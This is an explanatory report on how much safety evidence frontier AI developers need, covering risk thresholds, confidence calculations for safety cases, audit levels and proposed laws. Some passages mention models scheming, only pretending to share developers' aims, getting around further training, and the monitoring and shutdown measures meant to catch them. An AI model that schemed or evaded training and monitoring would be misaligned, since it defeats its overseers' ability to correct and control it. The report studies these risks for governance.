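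METR then examined the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. On 10 November, it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. The amended prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress.

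The two statements are compatible, but they leave some of the policy's obligations unclear. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but its newest released model has not, a reader cannot easily tell whether the duty applies. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks it should and, in most circumstances, resume just as freely.

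None of this proves that commercial interests affected the ratings. A careful company could also have struggled with such a vague threshold, and Anthropic invited an outside organisation that publicly disagreed with it. However, when METR's staff reviewed the misalignment argument in October, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

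METR got much more access for its November work, including extensive unpublished data. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Outsiders must still rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

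Self-assessment is common in the older industries too. Carmakers rate their own hazards and choose their own assessors, and engineers employed by aircraft manufacturers do much of the FAA's software oversight. But those engineers use a scale that their employer did not write alone. Boeing could misjudge the failure of MCAS as major, but it could not change the definition of "major". An AI developer can both get the rating wrong and redefine the level. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026.

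### The case for self-written levels

A standards committee would have struggled to keep up with AI developers. The revision that produced DO-178C took seven years, and the aviation committee on machine learning, formed in 2019, still had only a draft in late 2026, for fixed models below level B. OpenAI placed new restrictions on Astra within days of a worrying test result, at a time when there was no agreed standard for models that can attack computer systems.

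Developers also know things that a committee would have to learn from them, because they can inspect a model during training, read its internal activity and see how people try to misuse it. OpenAI's monitoring depends on this kind of access. Few outsiders could have specified the monitoring in advance, or known that it would take a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Self-written policies also let companies try rules and find out which ones fail. Anthropic learned that testing every three months led to rushed evaluations, and that nobody could justify its sixfold margin. A standard written in 2023 might have locked in both requirements for years. Other companies copied the general approach, and according to GovAI's analysis, the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

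This kind of learning depends on companies publishing their mistakes. Aviation has official investigators who examine accidents and share their findings, while AI developers mostly choose what to disclose. A company can also learn the wrong lesson, for instance by dropping a requirement because it was inconvenient. Speed is the easiest benefit to defend, since new capabilities need initial thresholds and safeguards. But speed is a weaker reason for letting the same company decide whether its evidence is good enough. Anthropic's policy suggests that third parties should eventually make that decision for all frontier developers, and Amodei now proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

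## 2024 to 2026: attempts to work out when assurance is enough

The developers' frameworks specify which capabilities require which safeguards, but not how small the remaining risk must be or how sure a developer must be of that. Without both limits, nobody can tell when assurance work is finished. Since 2024, researchers have looked for ways to set these limits.

### How safe is safe enough

A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, such as a rule that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes risk thresholds as more principled but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable.

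Other industries publish such limits. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies set a risk threshold first and work backwards from it to capability thresholds. To do this, a company has to describe each step from the AI's abilities to the harm and put a number on it. In an invented example, 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, half of them use the AI, and its help raises each one's chance of success by one in 1,000. The AI then adds

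20 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.01

successful attempts a year, or one per century. If the threshold is one per thousand years, the company needs safeguards that block nine-tenths of the help. If only two groups a year try, the same AI meets the threshold with no safeguards at all. The answer depends heavily on the number of groups, which nobody knows well.

For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They also warn that a strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. But a company that commits to a limit before it sees the test results will find it harder to persuade itself afterwards that the remaining risk is acceptable. This benefit remains even if the estimates are poor, provided that someone outside the company checks them.

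The British "reasonably practicable" rule looks easier because it needs no fixed limit in the middle band. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest it for frontier AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They note that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Under the rule, a company could still release the model once the cost of further safeguards was grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

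But that comparison needs a finite benefit. If the harm counts as infinite, no cost is ever disproportionate and the company can never stop adding safeguards. With a finite harm, the answer depends on the estimates again. Suppose a catastrophe is valued at $1 trillion and a safeguard cuts its probability by one in 20,000, for an expected benefit of $50 million. A regulator who set the limit at ten times the benefit would require the company to spend up to $500 million on the safeguard. If the safeguard actually cut the probability by one in 2 million, the limit would be $5 million.

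### Who may set the limit

People's tolerance of a risk depends on who bears it and who benefits from it. Bloomfield and Rushby point to Britain, where a public inquiry into nuclear safety led to a published account of how the safety regulator makes these decisions. They also report a judgement that people find death caused by an autonomous vehicle 100 times less tolerable than death caused by a human driver. If tolerance varies that much, regulators can't simply apply a risk limit for cars or aircraft to AI.

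Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now but consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define them. Whoever sets a threshold must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty. Levy and Perl want an authority to publicly set the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system. They compare this rate to a speed limit, which reflects an accident rate that society has implicitly accepted but doesn't guarantee that everyone who obeys it is safe.

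Safety engineers call the person or body that accepts a remaining risk the risk owner. For now, this is usually the developer. Feakins and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. The developer may accept the rest as a residual risk, and the people outside the company who could be harmed have no say in whether 1% is low enough. The figure alone also doesn't establish the level of risk, which depends on how often a model would have the opportunity to scheme in real use and how much damage would follow.

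### Three ways to put a number on confidence

Even with an agreed limit, a developer would have to decide how sure it must be that its model meets that limit. Barrett and colleagues describe three ways to arrive at a probability.

An internal probability is part of the safety claim, as in "the chance of cyberattacks costing over $1 billion is at most 1%", so the argument and evidence have to support that number. An external probability describes how much to trust the argument. For example, a reviewer might be 90% sure of the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

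The indirect way is to follow a standard that defines the relevant probabilities. Barrett and colleagues mention ISO 26262 and DO-178C, but DO-178C doesn't quite fit because its software levels don't imply a failure rate. No such standard exists for frontier AI.

A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. "No cyber risk" is a strong claim that is hard to believe, while the evidence may justify much more confidence in a weaker claim that allows a stated amount of risk. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer internal probabilities, which are well-argued numbers for the system itself, to external ones, which only rate an existing argument. Aiming for an internal probability encourages engineers to change the design until the number is good enough.

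Barrett and colleagues studied the external kind, partly to look for a stopping rule. For a system of low criticality, a team could choose a target such as 90% and stop work on reaching it. For the most critical systems, the researchers thought the need for maximum effort might be clear without such a rule. They placed the models of early 2025 near the lower end of criticality for cyber misuse, so cyber misuse was a reasonable place to try the idea. That has changed since OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, and it is no longer plausible to argue that the most capable models are unable to help an attacker.

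### How Assurance 2.0 works

Barrett and colleagues did their calculations with a method that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). A team first builds a safety case in which every claim follows logically from the claims below it, down to the evidence. The team then searches for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine part of the case if upheld. The doubt may be that a claim is false, that the evidence for it is poor, or that the evidence is sound but does not support the claim.

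The team must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept what is left as a minor residual risk. It calculates probabilities only after this.

Assurance 2.0 also asks how much each piece of evidence changes a reviewer's mind. One measure is

P(C | E) − P(C),

the probability of a claim C after seeing evidence E, minus its probability before. If reviewers were already 90% sure that a model could not write new kinds of malware, a test that takes them to 95% has added only five points. If they started at 40%, the same test has added 55. A developer that reported only the final 95% would hide this difference. Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how large the change must be, and Barrett and colleagues presume that this depends on the system's criticality.

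In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) insist on sound logic at every level of criticality. For less critical systems, they would accept less evidence and rigour to save money. They think numerical confidence could help engineers decide rationally how much to reduce these, for instance from one level of DO-178C or ISO 26262 to another.

### A cyber safety case with seven parts

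Barrett and colleagues tried the method on part of a safety case about new kinds of cyberattack, which they expanded from a template by Goemans and colleagues. Nobody can test whether a model could carry out an attack nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to watch for such attacks after release. The developer claims it would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

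Three steps support this claim. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, the team updates the safety case within five days, and the company switches the model off within one more day. The evidence for each step depends on an assumption, for example that a successful shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. The seventh part is the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay. The values are made up for illustration:

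| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Switch the model off within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No delay between the steps | (none needed) | 0.8 |

The product method multiplies the probabilities. For a claim C with supporting claims S₁ to Sₙ and an assumption W,

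P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

Applied to all seven values, it gives

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17,

or 0.2 after rounding. The sum-of-doubts method is more pessimistic. Doubt is one minus confidence, and the method assumes the worst case, in which the doubts simply add up:

P(C) ≥ P(W) + P(S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) − n.

The seven doubts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. The lower bound on confidence is therefore 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which the method raises to 0 because a probability cannot be negative.

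Barrett and colleagues then asked how confident one would need to be in each of the seven parts, if all were equally certain, to be 95% confident in the whole claim. If p is the confidence in each part, the product method requires p⁷ = 0.95, and the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95. Both give a p of about 99.3%.

Barrett and colleagues stop at seven parts, but a complete safety case is much larger. Extending their arithmetic to 100 equal parts raises the required confidence in each to about 99.95%, leaving a doubt of 1 in 2,000. If confidence in each part stayed at 99.3%, multiplying the confidences would give only about 50% for the whole, and adding the doubts would guarantee no more than 30%. Some parts concern human behaviour, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would reduce doubt about that to 1 in 2,000.

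### When the parts depend on one another

The product method is correct only if the parts are independent, and these probably aren't. The same team and budget may cover monitoring, updates and shutdown. The product understates confidence if good management makes all three more likely to work, but may overstate it if they compete for the same engineers.

The sum of doubts gives a lower limit on overall confidence that holds however the parts are related, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption here too. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this method for correlated claims. The upper limit is the confidence in the weakest part. If we don't know how the parts are related, the illustrative values allow any result from 0 to 0.6. With 99.3% confidence in every part, the range is only 95.1% to 99.3%. Dependence therefore matters most when the evidence is weak, as it usually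 is in frontier AI.

Both methods also assume that every part is necessary, so adding a part can only lower the result. A team that carefully writes down its assumptions therefore gets a worse score than one that leaves them out. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by adjusting the values by hand, but those adjustments are subjective and hard for others to reproduce.

Some arguments have alternatives, which improve the result. Imagine that the developer watches criminals' chat groups and also receives attack reports from other companies' security teams, and that each source has an 80% chance of revealing a new attack within a day. If both had to work, the chance would be 64%. If either is enough and they fail independently, it is

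1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%.

If nobody can show that they fail independently, the developer can safely claim only 80%. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume independence here.

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that they "no longer recommend" either formula for general use. The formulas always gave very low confidence in the top claim, and the shape of the argument hardly affected the result. Their new method starts with the reason a claim has several supporting claims. Those claims may answer the same concern in diverse ways, in which case confidence can increase, or they may cover different circumstances. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the old formulas for certain kinds of step. The cyber example may well be one of them, since the detection, update and shutdown must all succeed in turn. If so, the new method would not raise its score much.

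### Whether to trust the numbers

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence. They tried to reproduce each published example, then looked for a similar case in which the technique gave an implausible answer, and found one for nine of the 12. Only two proposals included any empirical assessment, and most relied on a single worked example with a believable result.

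One of the proposals calculates confidence in a computation as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a proof that the software meets that specification. This average could mislead. If the specification is almost certainly wrong and the proof is perfect, the average is middling, even though the software will almost certainly do the wrong thing.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these counterexamples. That removes one objection, but Graydon and Holloway had also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies. A method can avoid every known counterexample even if no one has checked its predictions.

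Practitioners are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. One viewed quantitative methods positively, 13 viewed them negatively, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The supporter had used Bayesian networks, which model how probabilities depend on one another, and had found that experts could give useful estimates. The sample is small, but a developer should probably not expect an assessor to accept its 95% at face value.

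Avoiding numbers has its own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But they also note that before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that ignored much of the uncertainty.

The numbers look most useful for comparisons. In the cyber example, one doubt is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks, and another is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting the first would raise confidence in the detection evidence from 0.6 to 0.85 and the overall figure from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the second would raise the overall figure only to 0.20. They combine these gains with the probability that each doubt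 is justified and the effort needed to settle it, and conclude that the team should investigate detection first. That ranking could be right even if 0.17 is far from the truth, but the team can't use it to decide when it has enough assurance to stop.

### Language models as forecasters

Barrett and colleagues had no panel of experts to supply inputs for the formulas, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst. The copies followed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. The process ended when the estimates were close enough together or after five rounds.

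Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The copies also tended to disagree more on questions that the panel got wrong, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

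The panel then judged eight doubts about the cyber safety case. It rated seven of them 62% to 73% likely to be justified, including the doubt that developers have incentives not to shut a model down (67%). It rated the eighth, that models might scheme and get around further training, 19% likely to be justified. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the answers varied by only a few percentage points.

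Repeatable answers can still be wrong, because copies of one model have the same training and may share the same blind spots, whatever roles they play. The panel also tended to avoid extreme probabilities, which may have helped it on ordinary questions. But a large safety case needs values such as 99.95%, and 100 questions are too few to test whether a forecaster is reliable at that level. Showing this reliability with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 such forecasts without a miss. Newer models may well forecast better than GPT-4o-mini, but it would be just as hard to find enough questions to test them. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from AI.

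### What frontier safety cases leave out

Better numbers would not help if the safety case covered the wrong things. Feakins and colleagues compared safety cases for frontier AI with practice in older industries and found that the AI cases mostly start too late, concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. These cases often argue that the model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers test engines against bird strikes, but the safety case for an engine also rests on decisions made throughout its development to reduce the danger. For an AI model, those decisions would include what data to train it on and whether to adopt a design that hides the model's reasoning.

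Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis inconsistent. Some authors count a harm only if it costs billions of dollars or kills thousands of people. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected losses reach that size, and who decides. A developer that applied such a cut-off strictly could overlook a smaller failure with the same cause as a catastrophic one.

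One of their criticisms is that the template Barrett and colleagues used supported the claim of no risk from new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues supplied their own argument, and a different one would have produced different numbers.

Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that approves a decision already made. They recommend that developers keep a log of hazards from the start of development and update the safety case until they retire the model. They also see AI Safety Levels as a possible counterpart to safety integrity levels, and would like industry standards for the hazards behind each level. Engineers in other industries derive detailed safety requirements from such standards, which frontier AI lacks.

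This is a convincing account of what a safety case should cover, but it leaves out how much evidence is enough. Its example, which covers weapons and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, links each claim to existing research but sets no standard for how strong that research has to be.

### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl propose certifying a system by measuring its failure rate. An authority first sets the acceptable rate, δ, and the range of input variation the system must handle. A tester without access to the system's workings then estimates its failure rate, and certifies the system only if an upper limit on that rate is no higher than δ. Anyone can repeat the test and overturn the certificate. This is an advantage over a safety case, which an outsider may be able to dispute but not rerun.

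Their example is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They divide this allowance among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. If ω is how often each condition occurs and P is the probability of failure in that condition, then

ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ δ.

The tester takes images in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian, adds small random disturbances, and records the system's confidence in its highest-ranked wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the tester can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The average over many images, plus a margin for sampling error, gives the upper limit.

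Levy and Perl present this as a proof of concept, and the sample it needs is enormous. The margin comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin t and a probability α that the limit is wrong, the number of images is

n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2t²).

If t is 10⁻⁹ and α is 1%, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images per second, the test would take about 73,000 years. A limit of one failure in 1,000 would need only 2.3 million images, so the method could work for components whose failures do little harm.

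Normality is also a large assumption at such low rates. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand disturbed images can show that the middle of the distribution looks normal, but they contain almost no information about what happens that far out. Butler and Finelli had much the same problem in 1993, when they extrapolated failure rates from early bug repairs.

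Language models' scores often fail the normality check when the disturbances are random typing errors. In one comparison, the method still estimated a model's robustness at 94.44%, against a true value of 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters at that level of robustness, but it is 1.7 million times the entire allowance for the brake.

The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, and Levy and Perl leave open how to govern general-purpose models. Their strongest idea is to set a public limit before testing starts. This doesn't depend on the statistics, so a regulator could require it whatever method the developer then used to show that it had met the limit.

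### When the best available assurance is too weak

The two limits are connected. Suppose that a model is harmless if its safety case is right, and causes a catastrophe with probability h in a given year if the case is wrong. With a tolerable yearly risk of r, the developer can afford a doubt of at most

r ÷ h.

If r is one in 10,000 and h is 10%, the doubt must not exceed 0.1%, so the developer must be at least 99.9% confident. At 95% confidence, the risk would be fifty times the limit. Both inputs are invented, but less severe assumptions would still require more confidence than anyone has justified for a frontier model. A developer could therefore do all the assurance work it knows how to do and still not reach the required confidence.

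Monitoring after release doesn't necessarily close the gap. In the cyber example, the developer relies on monitoring because it can't foresee new kinds of attack. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment before anyone accepts remaining doubts about the monitoring, so the assessors would have to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

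Developers can also change the system to make the safety argument easier. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of people fearing that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Showing that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material is far more convincing than calculating that an explosion is unlikely. The equivalent for AI would be a model that had never learned anything useful about weapons. Feakins and colleagues think developers can't completely remove such knowledge, because the training data are too large.

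A company could also make a wrong decision less harmful, for example by offering a model only to a few hundred vetted users and keeping the ability to withdraw it within an hour. If that reduced h from 10% to 0.1%, the required confidence would fall from 99.9% to 90%. Publishing the model's weights would raise both h and the required confidence.

If no change to the model or its release makes the required confidence achievable, more testing of the same kind can't justify the release. Under the British rule for intolerable risks, the company would then have to withhold the model, much as the aviation committee on machine learning excluded levels A and B from its draft standard.

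## 2025 to 2026: audits, laws and public standards proposed for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers still have no equivalent of DO-178C or ISO 26262, but since 2025 lawmakers, researchers and developers have produced many rules and proposals. Most involve outside checks, and some would sort models by how dangerous they are. No government has yet specified how much safety evidence a developer needs at each level of danger.

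### AI Assurance Levels 1 to 4

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make audit reports on AI companies comparable. Without them, two auditors could both report finding no serious problems at a company, one after three weeks and the other after three years. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies.

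| Level | Length of the audit | What the auditors can examine | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, with its safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Already possible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the models' internals, safety cases, records of decisions, and staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
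| AAL-3, high | Several years | All the models, and any system, process or decision in the company | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels are based on the assumption that large investments would start soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first audits at AAL-1.

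For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. This gap illustrates what auditors at each level might find. At AAL-1, they would probably have tested the public product and accepted the company's statements about everything else. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of examining a company's most visible system and assuming that it is typical of the company.

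At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff about what happens in practice, and check that the models they examined are the ones customers get. They can detect carelessness and selective reporting. But they still work from samples, so they would have found Anthropic's gap only if they happened to look at the contractors' platforms. Auditors at AAL-3 can examine anything and monitor the company continuously, so they would have had a good chance of finding it.

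AAL-4 is for cases where a company might be trying hard to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China. AAL-4 would have added little in Anthropic's case, because the gap was an accident.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the level matters. Suppose that one company in five has a serious hidden flaw, and that an AAL-1 audit finds such a flaw 30% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only from 20% to

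0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

If an AAL-3 audit finds such a flaw 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that the flaw exists to about 1%. A reader who knew only that the company had passed an audit would not know which of these two cases applied.

Auditors must also be more independent at higher levels. At AAL-1, they disclose conflicts of interest in the usual way. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and at AAL-3 someone other than the company must pay for the audit.

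### Choosing an assurance level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This group might include any company that, in the past year, built a system within three months of the state of the art. They also advise weighing the cost of an audit against the consequences of a wrong conclusion, and choosing a higher level where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. They deliberately do not specify which models need AAL-3 or AAL-4.

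An AAL describes how far to trust an auditor's conclusion, whereas an ASIL, despite the similar name, comes from a hazard and determines how rigorously engineers must work. An AAL-3 audit could therefore establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

An authority could combine the AALs with a scale of hazards, for example by requiring AAL-3 for any model that can attack critical infrastructure. ISO 26262 similarly requires a more independent assessor at higher ASILs. This would determine how thorough the outside audit must be, but not how strong the developer's own evidence must be.

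### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts most AI systems by use, so software that screens job applicants faces stricter requirements than a spam filter. General-purpose models have no single use, and the Act treats them separately. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger, just as a program's length is only a rough guide to the harm its failure could cause.

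The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act states these duties briefly, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 adds detail for companies that choose to sign it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories follow a set process to list a model's risks and consider the nature and sources of each. They must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't drop manipulation from its assessment the way OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

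The Code then requires signatories to define their own tiers of risk, decide which tiers are acceptable and justify the decision. They must bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. The AI Office can question a company's reasoning, and the European Commission can enforce the duties under the Act from August 2026. But the Code has no table that officials could use to check whether a tier is acceptable or the evidence is sufficient.

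### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a frontier safety framework that explains how they identify catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards they apply, and how they use outside assessors. The law doesn't require them to pass an outside audit.

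Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. A developer that finds its framework too strict can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Most of the changes Anthropic made to its policy would probably have been lawful under this rule.

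According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's law deliberately relies on companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and in exchange gives public bodies some means of verifying their claims. Important choices remain open, including how detailed the frameworks must be. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

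New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Like California, New York lets developers set the thresholds and decide the amount of evidence.

The three sets of rules differ in the risks they cover. According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The two state laws fully cover only information security and leave out social harms.

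Following the rules may not be enough to make a model safe. METR (2025) published a template for a developer's framework, drawn mainly from the EU Code and partly from SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A small company could use it to prepare its paperwork, but would still have to work out what level of safety it needed.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Neither state law sets a minimum score, so a low score might embarrass a company but would not by itself put it in breach.

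### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

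The accord's first deadline is 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By then, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

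An auditor who starts on 31 December could therefore have no internal standards to audit against for the first month. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A three-week test of one product and a three-year examination of the whole company would both satisfy the pledge to hire an auditor. If the companies stated which AAL they had chosen, outsiders could at least distinguish between such audits.

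### Proposals in Washington

Congress had several competing plans by early December 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), she wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write measurable, risk-based standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm. Systems with dangerous capabilities would face closer review. No covered model could be sold or put into public use until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

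This is close to how aviation works, with public standards, more scrutiny for greater danger, and approval before release. But NIST would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the framework as a set of principles for future laws, not a bill.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three other proposals, already drafted as legal text, in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

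| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | Models must meet government standards | The government must approve each covered model | No binding federal safety standards |

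The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with bipartisan support. It covers the models a company releases and those it uses only internally. It would let a federal AI centre limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

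### Official hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, is the proposal closest to a graded standard. It objects that AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Under its plan, NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

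This scale is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The AI levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, and check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk.

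This would stop companies from defining the levels themselves, though they could still misjudge which level a model belongs in. Anthropic's levels also came from biosafety, however, and a model's capabilities would still be hard to measure. The Department of Energy can sort most nuclear buildings by how much radioactive material they hold. No comparable measurement exists for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, because tests may fail to reveal that ability.

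The scale would also match hazards to safeguards, which is only part of what an aircraft software level does. The agencies would still have to decide how thoroughly a company must test each safeguard.

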